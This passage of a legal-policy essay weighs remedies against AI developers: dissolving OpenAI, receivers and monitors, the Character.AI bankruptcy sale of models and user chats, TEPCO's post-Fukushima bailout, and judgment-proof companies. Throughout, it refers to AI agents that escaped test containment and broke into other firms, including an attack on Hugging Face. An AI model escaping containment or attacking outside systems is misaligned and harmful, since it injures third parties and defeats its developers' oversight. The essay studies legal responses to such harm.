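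An AI developer could rely on only part of this reasoning. When its agents break into other companies, the victims are outsiders, so public harm, which was missing in the NRA case, would be much easier to show. But the judge's preference for a narrower remedy would apply in full, and the developer could point to several such remedies.

### Hall's case for revival

Hall, who wrote his article as a law student, argues that large companies treat fines as a business expense and pass the cost to customers. He cites General Motors, which received a $35 million federal fine after selling cars with a faulty ignition switch that killed at least 124 people. He adds that an attorney general can act even when the harm is spread so widely that no victim has a strong claim. After a chemical company polluted Chesapeake Bay, for instance, a judge dismissed seafood sellers' claims because their losses were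 too indirect.

Hall's General Motors example is weaker than it looks, because the company also paid a $900 million penalty and $595 million in a settlement. Volkswagen settled for nearly $15 billion over its cheating on emissions tests, and few boards would regard that as an ordinary expense. Hall's point about fines fits AI law better, since California can impose at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53.

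Hall's more original argument is that *Loper Bright* "reopened the door" to quo warranto by returning power to states and judges. In that 2024 decision, the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. But states never lost the power to revoke charters. They stopped using it because attorneys general preferred other remedies and companies could move elsewhere, and *Loper Bright* changes neither. At most, weaker federal agencies may give states a stronger reason to act.

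### The calls to dissolve OpenAI

The consumer group Public Citizen (2024) made the first prominent request on 9 January 2024, when it wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asking him to investigate whether to dissolve OpenAI's nonprofit. The letter was about the nonprofit's mission, not escaped agents. After Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, Public Citizen suspected that the commercial business now controlled the charity that was supposed to control it.

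California law allows a nonprofit to be dissolved for failing to carry out its purposes, and its assets must then go to a similar charity. Public Citizen wanted OpenAI's investors to pay the value of the nonprofit's rights into new foundations for AI ethics and safety. The nonprofit had reported only about $18.5 million in assets, but it also controlled a business valued at $86 billion, and Public Citizen argued that this control had additional value. It cited as a model Blue Cross of California, a health insurer whose conversion to a for-profit business had produced more than $3.2 billion for charitable foundations.

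The request had a legal weakness, because OpenAI's nonprofit was formed in Delaware and the sections Public Citizen cited are written for California nonprofits. Bonta could protect charitable assets in California, but Delaware's attorney general was probably the right person to seek dissolution. Both attorneys general let OpenAI restructure in 2025. Dissolving the nonprofit now could make OpenAI less safe, because the nonprofit's safety committee can halt releases. A court would have to transfer the committee's powers along with the assets.

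The 30 September 2026 interview *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?* (Marcus, 2026) discusses rogue agents with Zephyr Teachout, a Fordham law professor who once worked for New York's attorney general. It presents dissolution as the "most powerful tool" against companies that repeatedly break the law. Teachout also objects to people accepting OpenAI's statement that nobody intended the break-ins, because prosecutors would normally investigate such a claim. She wants prosecutors to demand the company's internal documents and find out who knew what, and when.

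Her advice to investigate first is sound, and it shows how far off dissolution is. The argument for dissolution depends on repeated lawbreaking, and no court has yet found that OpenAI broke the law even once through its agents. OpenAI has admitted to many escapes, but an escape is not automatically a violation. An attorney general who won one of the pending cases and then caught the company doing the same thing again would be in a much stronger position.

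As of early December 2026, no attorney general appears to have asked a court to dissolve an AI developer. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October to demand strong safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026). Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2 billion and civil penalties, mainly over harm to children. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026) lists five claims, none for dissolution. Even Florida's motion to stop new models would let OpenAI keep offering its existing ones, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026).

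### Employees, customers and politics

Dissolution hurts people who did nothing wrong. Hall acknowledges that past cases closed factories and put people out of work. AI researchers would probably find new jobs quickly, but customers might not replace a model so easily. A hospital or software firm that had built its systems around one would need time to test another. Judges would take this into account, which is one reason the power is easier to use on small firms. Progressive Charlestown's *Capital Punishment* (2019) mentions a travelling asphalt-paving company that North Dakota banned from the state.

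The owners may also start again elsewhere. After courts dissolved members of the sugar trust in the 1890s, the businesses reappeared as New Jersey corporations, much as Standard Oil did. An AI developer could move more easily than a refinery, since its main assets are its staff, its computing contracts and a set of files. A court could reduce the risk by barring the old owners from buying the model or particular executives from running a successor. Without such orders, dissolution might do little more than change the company's name.

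Large developers also consist of several companies. The post *punishing corporate crimes by dissolving*, on the programmer Richard Stallman's website, asks how a court should decide which of them to dissolve. Oregon has sued six OpenAI entities. If a court dissolved the one that ran the tests while another owned the model, the group could carry on almost unchanged. Stallman's site also points out that a national policy would fail if it depended on Delaware, where most large companies are incorporated. Delaware earns much of its revenue from companies that choose to incorporate there, so it has a financial reason to be lenient.

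Critics on the right worry instead that state officials will have too much power over AI companies. City Journal compares OpenAI's dependence on these officials to "an extortion racket" that could give politicians a veto over its products. The danger is real because attorneys general are usually elected and could use the threat of dissolution to extract concessions unrelated to safety. Hall worries that rich companies will lobby attorneys general to do nothing. Requiring proof of repeated violations in open court would limit the use of such threats but do little about lobbying.

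Revoking OpenAI's charter over the Hugging Face attack would be disproportionate on the facts known so far. The damage was modest, the company stopped the test once it traced the attack, and a judge could order better containment. Dissolution would be easier to justify if a developer had hidden serious escapes, disobeyed an injunction and then let its agents attack someone again. The court in the Ohio margarine case based its decision on that kind of defiance.

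### Who gets the model

In most dissolutions, the business ends with the company. A refinery stops refining when it has no workers, for example, but anyone with the right hardware can still run a copied AI model after its developer is dissolved. A receiver would therefore take charge of the weights and could hold, sell or destroy them.

A receiver who holds the weights gains time but has to guard them against theft. That would mean keeping the security staff, who might already be looking for other jobs, and paying them from money that would otherwise go to creditors. Customers would want the model to keep running in the meantime. There is a precedent for this in the Puerto Rican sugar case, where the court's receiver kept the business going until the final settlement. A receiver who did the same with an AI model would be operating the product that prompted the case.

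Selling the model raises the most money, as it would in a developer's bankruptcy. But the buyer also gets the model's flaws, and may know less about them than the staff who watched it escape.

Destruction removes the danger if no other copies exist, but victims may have to pay for it. Suppose a developer owes $3 billion, of which $1 billion is due to people its agents have harmed. It has $1 billion in cash and equipment and a model worth $4 billion. Leaving aside secured loans and legal costs, the results would be:

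| What the receiver does | Victims receive | Shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the model for $4 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Sells it for $2.5 billion, with safety conditions that lower the price | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Destroys it | About $333 million | Nothing |

An unrestricted sale barely punishes the owners, who exchange their shares for cash. A conditional sale is fairer in this example, because the shareholders bear the whole cost of the conditions. The court could require the buyer to prove that it can contain the model and to accept outside inspection. Delaware's power to make "just and equitable" orders seems broad enough to impose such conditions, although no court appears to have tested it on an AI model. If no buyer could meet them, destroying the model would be safer, and the state could compensate the victims.

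None of these options would deal with copies outside the receiver's control, including those that cloud companies held under licence. If a model had already escaped, dissolving the company could make matters worse by dispersing the people best able to find it.

### Receivers, monitors and partial bans

A court could appoint a receiver instead of dissolving the company. Delaware's ordinary receivership law is little help, because it covers insolvent companies and only a creditor or shareholder can apply. California's Unfair Competition Law, which LASST is using against OpenAI, is more promising because it lets a judge appoint a receiver when necessary to stop an unlawful or unfair practice, even if the company is solvent and chartered elsewhere.

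A receiver could suspend dangerous tests on the first day while the business kept serving customers and earning money to pay victims. But it would be hard to find someone able to run an AI developer against its managers' wishes. Employees might leave, as most of OpenAI's threatened to do in 2023. Judges also usually reserve receivership for companies whose managers have committed fraud or ignored earlier orders.

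A court can leave a company's managers in place and appoint a monitor to watch them and report back. The most relevant precedent is the fraud case against Donald Trump's businesses. In September 2023 a New York judge cancelled their business certificates and asked for candidates to oversee their dissolution, as The New Republic's *This Stunning Court Ruling Could Destroy the Trump Organization* reported. Five months later he withdrew the cancellation and relied on an independent monitor and a compliance director instead. Judges don't always think a monitor is necessary, and the judge in the NRA case refused to appoint one.

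Courts can also take away one of a company's powers and leave the others intact. In the 1930s and 1940s, judges in Ohio and Oregon found that companies selling glasses had been practising optometry illegally. The judges banned the practice but let the companies survive. *Maryland Corporations and Associations Section 3-513*, published by Justia, similarly allows a court to order a company to correct the fault instead of forfeiting its charter. For an AI developer, a court could prohibit tests of autonomous hacking until the developer showed it could contain them.

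*Reconstituting Corporate Power & Accountability*, an article in the Texas Law Review, proposes that states prosecute criminal companies and restructure them as public benefit corporations. The restructuring would have no effect on OpenAI or Anthropic, which are already public benefit corporations.

A monitor combined with a partial ban fits the July attack best. The attack on Hugging Face began four days after OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, so a monitor who could only write reports might have told the judge too late. A monitor with authority to keep the tests closed could have prevented the attack, in which case nobody would have had to decide what to do with the model.

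## The bankruptcy of Character.AI

A Delaware court is handling the sale of Character.AI, a bankrupt AI company whose app lets people chat with invented characters. The company filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026. It failed because of high costs and lawsuits over harm to children, not because it lost control of an AI system. No court has yet had to sell the model of a dissolved AI developer, but a developer ruined by an escaped agent would probably go through the same procedure and face the same pressure to sell quickly.

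### Why Character.AI failed

Former Google engineers founded Character.AI almost five years ago, and by 2023 it was valued at $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026). In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license its technology and hired the founders and some of the researchers.

In October 2026 Character.AI still had more than 20 million monthly users, but it had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It blamed legal expenses and the price of computing power and AI talent, as CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports. It estimated its assets and its debts at $50 million to $100 million each, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026).

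The best-known lawsuit came from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to one of Character.AI's chatbots. In her case, a federal judge in Florida let a product claim over a chatbot go forward. In early 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' suits. At the first bankruptcy hearing, Character.AI had preliminary settlements with five families.

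State governments were also suing Character.AI. Kentucky sued in January for civil penalties and an order to stop the company from deploying dangerous technology, The Record reports. Pennsylvania sued in May because a chatbot had allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

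Character.AI looked for a buyer or investor before filing for bankruptcy, but the lawsuits and regulatory risk put them off, according to *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026), a Russian account of the court papers. Bankruptcy made the company easier to sell because a buyer could take its assets without most of its legal problems.

### The automatic stay

A bankruptcy filing halts lawsuits and debt collection without a judge's order. This halt is called the automatic stay. A family that had not settled with Character.AI would have to stop its suit and file a claim in the bankruptcy, or ask the judge to lift the stay. If the claim needed a trial, an ordinary federal court would hold it, because bankruptcy judges cannot try claims for injury or death.

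The stay generally protects only the bankrupt company. Families could still sue Google or Character.AI's founders.

The exception for governments covers cases that enforce their police or regulatory powers. Kentucky can still seek an order against the chatbots and ask a court to set penalties, but it cannot collect the money outside the bankruptcy. Courts look at whether a state is mainly protecting the public or trying to recover money. Kentucky's main claims are about dangerous practices and children's data, so they should qualify. Kilpatrick's *Kentucky Enforcement Action Against Character .AI* (2026) also lists a claim for unjust enrichment, which is less certain to qualify.

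A state can sometimes enforce an order even if obeying it uses money that would otherwise go to creditors. In *Penn Terra* (1984), the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Delaware's bankruptcy judges let Pennsylvania require a bankrupt mining company to repair damaged land. If OpenAI went bankrupt, California could probably continue its suit over rogue agents and seek an order for better containment. LASST's suit would stop, because LASST is a private party.

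### Disney's opening bid

Before an auction, a bankrupt company often signs a contract with a "stalking horse", a first bidder whose offer sets the minimum price. Disney agreed on 13 October to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's technology, including its systems for moderating chats and estimating users' ages. It did not want the app or the users' data. The licence is non-exclusive, so Character.AI could sell the same technology to others.

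Disney had already hired most of the people who understood the technology. It took 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, according to *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a report by the Swedish outlet Realtid. One of them was the former chief executive, Karandeep Anand. Under an agreement signed in September, Disney let these employees help keep Character.AI running during the sale.

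Creditors receive nothing from the $180 million, which is nine times the price of the licence. A coalition of 41 states argued that the hiring had made the company less attractive to other bidders. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, also objected to the sale process.

Character.AI responds that its employees were losing faith and that it feared it could not survive more departures. It may well be right that Disney prevented a complete collapse. A company does not own its employees, and most of the $180 million pays for work they have yet to do. But if Disney paid part of it to get the team without buying the company, that part resembles a purchase price that went to the staff instead of the creditors.

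Dick (2026) describes the case as an "emerging playbook" for preserving AI capabilities. It preserves them mainly for the company that hires the staff.

On 4 November Judge Brendan Shannon approved the rules for the auction despite the objections. He postponed his decision on the legal releases that Disney and the former employees had negotiated.

### The auction

Disney's bid left the app itself without a buyer. On 14 November Character.AI chose an opening bidder for it, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed in Delaware the day before. The new company offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take over some existing obligations. It would receive a $350,000 break-up fee if another bidder won, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026).

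Character.AI wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge approved the bid only after the company disclosed that the money came from the investment firm Octave.

The auction took place on 1 December, seven weeks after the bankruptcy filing, and raised the cash price for the app from $10 million to $24.7 million. The table shows the two sales Character.AI announced the next day, as described by CNA and in the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

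| | App and business | Technology licence |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Smirks and Pangs | Disney |
| Price | $24.7 million in cash; more than $32 million including other benefits | $20 million |
| What the buyer gets | Brand, website, apps, AI models, adult users' accounts and chats | Permanent, non-exclusive licence to some technology; some of the company's legal claims |
| What it does not get | Accounts and data of users under 18 | The app and users' data |

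Another company, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the app if the first sale falls through. Character.AI hopes to complete both sales around 31 December.

The judge still has to approve both sales, and he scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. On 3 December the attorneys general and the official reviewing users' privacy asked him to postpone the hearing by a week, according to *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026). As of early December, no decision on the delay or either sale is known.

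### What the buyer of a model owns

A bankrupt company's property includes almost everything it has a legal interest in, so model weights should count. The rights a buyer gets are less clear. Morgan Lewis's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) warns that disputes over what a company "owns" in its AI systems could strongly affect a bankruptcy. American copyright law requires human authorship, which training a model may not involve. A developer may therefore depend on trade-secret law, which protects the weights only while they remain secret.

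Futurism reports that Anand said Character.AI had stopped building its own large language models and relied increasingly on open ones such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama. So at least some of the models in the sale are probably modified versions of models that anyone can download. Character.AI can sell its own changes, but the original developers' licences still apply. Most of the $24.7 million is probably for the brand and its users.

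A leading developer's own model would be worth far more. But its data and licences could also complicate the sale, as Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* points out.

### Users' chats and the privacy ombudsman

Character.AI's first proposed sale included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to registered minors. Some users had discussed suicide or eating disorders with chatbots that posed as therapists. Others, including children, had been drawn into sexual conversations. The records also contained location data and risk scores for users the company had flagged.

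Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the judge to reject the sale. The proposed contract did not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or delete data when users asked, and it allowed the buyer to resell the data, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG on AI selling user conversations* (2026).

Character.AI's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' information when selling its assets. But another notice on its website said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and some of its chatbots had promised to keep conversations private. Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that this ambiguity led the US Trustee to ask for a consumer privacy ombudsman. Congress created this position for sales that may break a company's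 promises about personal data. The ombudsman reports to the judge on the risks and how to reduce them, but cannot block a sale.

The judge ordered the appointment of an ombudsman on 17 November. He gave the ombudsman the narrower task that Character.AI had proposed instead of the broader one the states wanted, according to *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (Sullivan, 2026).

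Privacy protections can lower the sale price of a bankrupt company's assets, leaving less for creditors. When the bookseller Borders went bankrupt in 2011, the ombudsman recommended that Barnes & Noble ask customers for permission before taking their data. Barnes & Noble replied that this "would destroy the value of the transaction", and the judge eventually approved a sale that let customers opt out. Because few people answer such messages, a buyer gets most customers' data under an opt-out rule but little of it if it needs permission.

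After the auction Character.AI said it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. It added that adults' chats were going to a company that would keep running the app, not to a data broker. The exclusion meets the states' most serious objection, but it has two gaps:

- **Children with adult accounts.** A child who gave a false age may be registered as an adult. Character.AI also estimates users' ages, but no such system is perfect.
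- **Models trained on the chats.** The states say the company used chats to train and improve its product, according to the National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026). If those included children's chats, the buyer may get models that learned from them. The FTC has made companies delete models for similar reasons.

Alaska's acting attorney general is also concerned that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's limits on children's use, because they are voluntary (Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). Chatbot laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut take effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the planned sale. The new owner will have to obey them, because a bankruptcy sale can free a buyer from old claims but not from future regulation.

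### What injured families can recover

Bankruptcy law often lets a buyer take assets "free and clear" of earlier debts and claims. Character.AI asked for this protection in both sales. Creditors keep their claims but have to seek payment from the money the sales raise.

In a 2003 case about the airline TWA, the federal appeals court for Delaware read the rule broadly, holding that American Airlines, which had bought TWA's assets, was not liable for earlier discrimination claims by TWA's employees. If Judge Shannon approves similar terms, a family whose child was harmed before the sale probably could not sue Smirks and Pangs for that harm. If the app harms a child after the sale, the family can sue the new owner for its own conduct.

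Disney also wants protection, because families could otherwise argue that a company that hired most of the staff and licensed the technology was really Character.AI under a new name. The draft order for Disney's purchase says that the deal is not a merger and that Character.AI remains responsible for its own debts.

Injured families are usually unsecured creditors, who rank just ahead of shareholders. Suppose the two sales bring in $44.7 million, there are no secured loans, the costs and other priority claims take $14.7 million, and unsecured creditors are owed $60 million. The remaining $30 million would pay half of each unsecured claim, so a family owed $1 million would receive $500,000.

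Delay would reduce that payment. If Character.AI lost another $8.5 million before completing the sales, the family would get about $360,000. The actual losses should be lower than before, because Disney now pays most of the former staff. But a bankruptcy judge has good reason to worry about the cost of a long investigation, even one that protects the public.

The families who settled may not depend on this money, because Google also agreed to the settlements and an insurer may cover part of the cost. Neither company has published the terms. If Character.AI had paid a settlement from its own funds in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, a trustee could try to recover the payment and share it among all creditors.

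A free-and-clear order may not bind people who had no fair chance to object. General Motors sold its business to a new company free and clear in 2009. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York let some owners of cars with faulty ignition switches sue the new company. The old company had known or should have known about the defect but had not properly told those owners about the sale. Many victims of a rogue agent could be in the same position, because people do not always notice a break-in.

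### Why Purdue Pharma limits releases

A free-and-clear order protects a buyer from claims against the bankrupt company. The people who ran the company, or dealt with it before it failed, usually also want releases, which stop others from suing them for their own conduct. Since 2024, bankruptcy courts have had much less power to grant these releases.

Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits. The Sackler family, which owned the company, had taken about $11 billion out of it. The Sacklers did not file for bankruptcy, but offered to pay up to $6 billion if the court ended the opioid claims against them, including those of victims who did not agree. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that bankruptcy law does not allow a Chapter 11 plan to end claims in this way. The dissenting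 justices warned that the settlement would collapse and that victims might receive less as a result.

The Sacklers instead offered more. In November 2025 a judge approved a new plan under which they would pay up to $7 billion, and victims who refused the deal could still sue them. This suggests that victims can gain from being able to refuse a deal, though one case cannot show that they always will.

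Under *Purdue*, a Chapter 11 plan could not force families to give up claims against Character.AI's founders, former executives or Disney. The families can still agree to a release in return for money. *Purdue* concerned a plan, not a sale order, so Disney could argue that the rule does not apply to its purchase. That argument would be weak if the release covered Disney's own wrongdoing, which has nothing to do with the assets it is buying.

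*Purdue* does not prevent Character.AI from giving up its own claims. If Disney had harmed the company by hiring its staff, for example, the claim would belong to Character.AI, and any damages would go to its creditors. Disney's purchase includes "certain Company claims", which Character.AI did not identify in its announcement. If they include claims against Disney or the employees it hired, Disney could drop them. The judge should therefore ask what those claims are worth before he approves the price.

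The same problem could arise after a loss of control. Suppose a developer's executives ignored a model's repeated escapes and then joined a rival that bought the model. Victims could still sue the executives for their own conduct, but the developer's claim against the executives for poor oversight might belong to their new employer.

### If the asset were a dangerous model

Character.AI's models do not appear dangerous in the way an autonomous hacking agent is. No court is known to have decided how a bankrupt company should handle model weights that could cause serious harm if they reached the wrong buyer.

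A bankrupt developer would be under pressure to sell such a model for as much as possible, because it might be the only asset valuable enough to pay creditors. But the judge does not have to approve the highest bid. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) quotes the auction rules for Character.AI, which allow "higher or otherwise better offers". A developer could choose a lower bid from a company that has proven it can contain such a model, and the judge could refuse a sale to anyone else.

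To do that, the judge would need reliable information about the model and its buyer. The states complain that Character.AI gave bidders information about its safety failures that it did not give the court. They also point out that its contract with Smirks and Pangs allows foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn. Both problems would be much more serious in the sale of a hacking model. The US government can review and block some foreign purchases on security grounds, but only if it learns who the buyer is.

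Bankruptcy law provides an ombudsman for personal data but none for dangerous technology. A judge in Chapter 11 can appoint an examiner to investigate the company, and in 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that the judge must do so in many large cases if somebody asks. An examiner with technical help could find out whether the model had escaped before and who else had copies. It would be better if Congress required a report on these questions before any sale of a model with a record of escapes, because creditors have little reason to request a report that might lower the price.

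#### The duty to obey state law

A bankrupt company that keeps operating must obey the laws of the state where its property is. The attorneys general cite this rule, section 959(b) of title 28 of the US Code, to oppose Character.AI's sale of users' data. In their filing, quoted in *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (Athrappully, 2026), they write that bankruptcy "does not suspend the law".

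The rule could require a bankrupt developer to keep its model secure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased model weights. If a developer committed to certain security measures in its framework, it could not drop them simply because it had filed for bankruptcy.

Section 959(b), however, covers managing and operating property, and some courts have held that it does not apply when a company is only selling its assets. It also adds nothing to state law, which so far has little on who may own a dangerous model. SB 53's framework duty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so a company that failed slowly could fall below the threshold before it went bankrupt.

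#### Abandoning a model

If nobody will buy an asset and it costs money to keep, a bankrupt company or its trustee can ask to abandon it. In *Midlantic* (1986), the trustee of a waste-oil company could not sell a site in New York because cleaning it up would have cost more than it was worth. The site held more than 70,000 gallons of toxic oil in leaking containers. The trustee abandoned the site, removed the guards and turned off the fire-suppression system, and New York had to pay for the clean-up.

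The Supreme Court ruled five to four that a trustee cannot abandon property in breach of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. The Court added that this restriction is narrow and does not cover speculative future dangers.

A developer's trustee might want to abandon a model if no safe buyer came forward and guarding it cost $1 million a month. If the trustee stopped paying for security, somebody could steal the weights. *Midlantic* would help a state most if the model had already broken out of its test environment and a law required its owner to contain it. It would help much less if the model had only performed worryingly in tests. A trustee could say that, unlike the oil in *Midlantic*, files on a disconnected disk are not leaking.

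*Midlantic* can also make victims worse off. In the federal courts that cover Delaware, the cost of dealing with an environmental hazard during bankruptcy can count as an administrative expense, which ranks ahead of the claims of people already injured. If the same rule applied to the cost of guarding a model, each month of guarding it would leave $1 million less for earlier victims.

But destroying a model, unlike disposing of toxic waste, costs almost nothing. If no acceptable buyer exists, the judge could approve deletion once investigators have what they need, and creditors would lose little because the model could not lawfully be sold anyway. The case is harder if a careless buyer would pay billions for the model. *Midlantic* does not cover that case, because the trustee would be selling the model rather than abandoning it.

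#### Copies held by other companies

Bankruptcy law could make it harder to control copies outside the company. A bankrupt developer can usually stop performing a licence agreement. But section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a licensee of trade secrets or certain other intellectual property keep using them as long as it keeps paying. Congress added this protection in 1988 so that a supplier's bankruptcy would not ruin its customers. A cloud company with a licensed copy of a dangerous model could therefore keep running it after the developer had deleted its own copy.

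The automatic stay could also protect a model from deletion, because it forbids outsiders from taking control of the bankrupt company's property. A cloud provider could break the law if it erased a developer's weights because it thought they were dangerous, unless it first got the judge's permission. A state could act under the exception for public safety, but it would still need a law that the model or its owner had violated.

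## Harm larger than the company can pay

Character.AI's creditors will share a few tens of millions of dollars. A larger accident can cost far more than the company responsible is worth. After the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), owed several times its net worth in compensation, and the Japanese state kept it in business.

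### TEPCO after Fukushima

According to *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines* (Ramseyer, 2012), TEPCO had designed its Fukushima plant for a 5.7-metre tsunami, and the wave that hit it was 14 to 15 metres high. Three reactors melted down. Japanese law makes a nuclear plant's operator pay for all the damage even if the operator was careful, but limited liability still protects its shareholders.

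At the end of that month TEPCO had assets of 14.8 trillion yen and debts of 13.2 trillion, not counting compensation, according to Nagato's *Tax Losses and Excessive Risk Taking Under Limited Liability*. That left a net worth of 1.6 trillion yen, about $20 billion at the time. The law had also required it to arrange 120 billion yen of cover for the site.

By March 2026 TEPCO had paid 11.7 trillion yen in compensation, about a third of it for decontamination. It now expects the total to reach 13.8 trillion yen, more than eight times its net worth in 2011. Decommissioning the plant will cost at least another 5.8 trillion yen. These figures come from Japan's Board of Audit, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026).

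Most of the money came from the state. In August 2011 Japan's parliament created an agency to pass public funds to TEPCO, and by March 2026 TEPCO had received 11.5 trillion yen. TEPCO has no legal duty to repay these grants. Instead, the agency collects yearly contributions from all of Japan's nuclear operators and an extra one from TEPCO when the company can afford it. The other operators, which did not cause the accident, pay about two-thirds of the regular yearly contributions.

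In 2012 the state also put 1 trillion yen into TEPCO through the agency and took a majority of the votes. It plans to sell the shares to recover part of its money. The auditors estimate that it will get everything back by fiscal year 2050 if the shares sell for an average of 1,500 yen. In the year to March 2026 they averaged 615 yen. At that price, and with TEPCO's extra contribution at its present level, recovery would take until 2065. Neither estimate includes interest on the money the state has borrowed.

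### Why the state did not liquidate TEPCO

Nagato lists four reasons why TEPCO did not go through bankruptcy:

- No investor was likely to finance a reorganised company while nobody knew how large the bill would be.
- Victims would have had to file formal claims, which was unrealistic for people who had just lost their homes.
- Compensation would have had to wait for a reorganisation plan.
- TEPCO's bondholders had a legal right to payment before the victims.

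The last reason made a large difference. Suppose a liquidator had sold everything TEPCO owned for its full book value. After paying the bondholders 4.4 trillion yen, the liquidator would have had 10.4 trillion left for 13.8 trillion of compensation and 8.8 trillion of other debts, so victims would have received 46% of what they were owed. At half of book value, they would have received 13%. Somebody also had to keep cooling the wrecked reactors and supplying Tokyo with electricity.

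These are good reasons for paying the victims quickly and keeping the plants running, but they do not explain why lenders and shareholders were treated so leniently. Bondholders kept their full claims, and existing shareholders kept their shares, although the new shares issued to the state diluted their stakes. Nagato writes that corporate law scholars criticised this harshly. The state could have compensated victims directly and let the company's investors take the first losses.

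Japanese courts have held that the state is not liable for the accident, although taxpayers have financed most of the compensation. In September 2026, a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 plaintiffs and rejected their claim against the government, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*.

A government might likewise rescue an AI developer if its hospitals or armed forces depended on the company's models.

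### The 13 trillion yen judgment

TEPCO's shareholders sued its former executives on the company's behalf. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned the judgment on 6 June 2025, finding that they could not reasonably have predicted such a large tsunami, according to the Nippon.com article *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*.

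Ramseyer had argued the opposite in 2012. He lists four earlier earthquakes of about magnitude 8 or more off Japan's Sanriku coast since 1611, each followed by a tsunami, and calls the disaster a "high-probability event". But the plant stood south of that coast, so it was less obvious that a wave of that height would reach it.

Ramseyer argues that building reactors on a dangerous coast made financial sense for TEPCO, because the company could lose at most what its net assets would fetch in a hurried sale. He doubts that state ownership would have helped, because voters also want cheap electricity and prefer reactors to be near other people.

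The judgment against the executives would have had the same limit, because once a court orders people to pay more than they own, raising the figure from 1 trillion yen to 13 trillion makes no difference to them.

### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages that a court would award. Let *H* be the harm, *A* the company's assets after any claims that rank ahead of the victims', and *I* its insurance. The most that victims can receive from the company and its insurer is:

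payment = the smaller of *H* and (*A* + *I*)

Suppose a precaution lowers the yearly chance of an accident by *d*. If the harm (*H*) is larger than the company's assets (*A*) and insurance cover (*I*) combined, the precaution is worth *d* × *H* a year to society but only *d* × (*A* + *I*) to the company and its insurer together.

A hypothetical developer has $15 billion in assets and $5 billion of insurance. Each year there is a 2% chance that its agents will cause $100 billion of harm. Better containment would cost $500 million a year and reduce the chance to 1%. This would prevent an average of $1 billion of harm a year, twice what it costs. But the developer and its insurer can pay at most $20 billion, so together they would save an average of only $200 million a year, and the developer has no financial reason to buy the better containment.

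Even the $200 million depends on the insurer lowering its premium when the developer takes more care. If the premium stays the same, the developer saves only 1% of its own $15 billion, or $150 million.

The limit discourages precautions that make an accident smaller even more. If the developer installed a faster shutdown system that halved the harm to outsiders to $50 billion, it would still lose everything in an accident, so the system would save it no money.

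Limited liability can also attract investors to a project that should never have started. Nagato gives the example of a project with an 80% chance of earning 500 and a 20% chance of losing 5,000. On average it loses 600. An investor who runs it through a company with assets of 1,000 can lose only that 1,000, and so gains 200 on average.

Being close to insolvency can also make a company slightly more careful. The money it spends on safety would otherwise go to its creditors, so precautions cost its owners less than they seem to. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that this effect matters little for rare disasters. Trout also cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that companies take more risk when they cannot pay for the consequences.

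A company may expect to pay even less if it thinks a court will limit its liability or the government will rescue it. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair. Economists call the expectation of a government rescue charity hazard. TEPCO's shareholders lost less than they would have in a liquidation, and owners of other essential businesses could reasonably take that into account.

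### Which developers could pay $20 billion

Trout asks which AI developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is about the most that any company can insure commercially. Using finances from mid-2025, he reached these conclusions:

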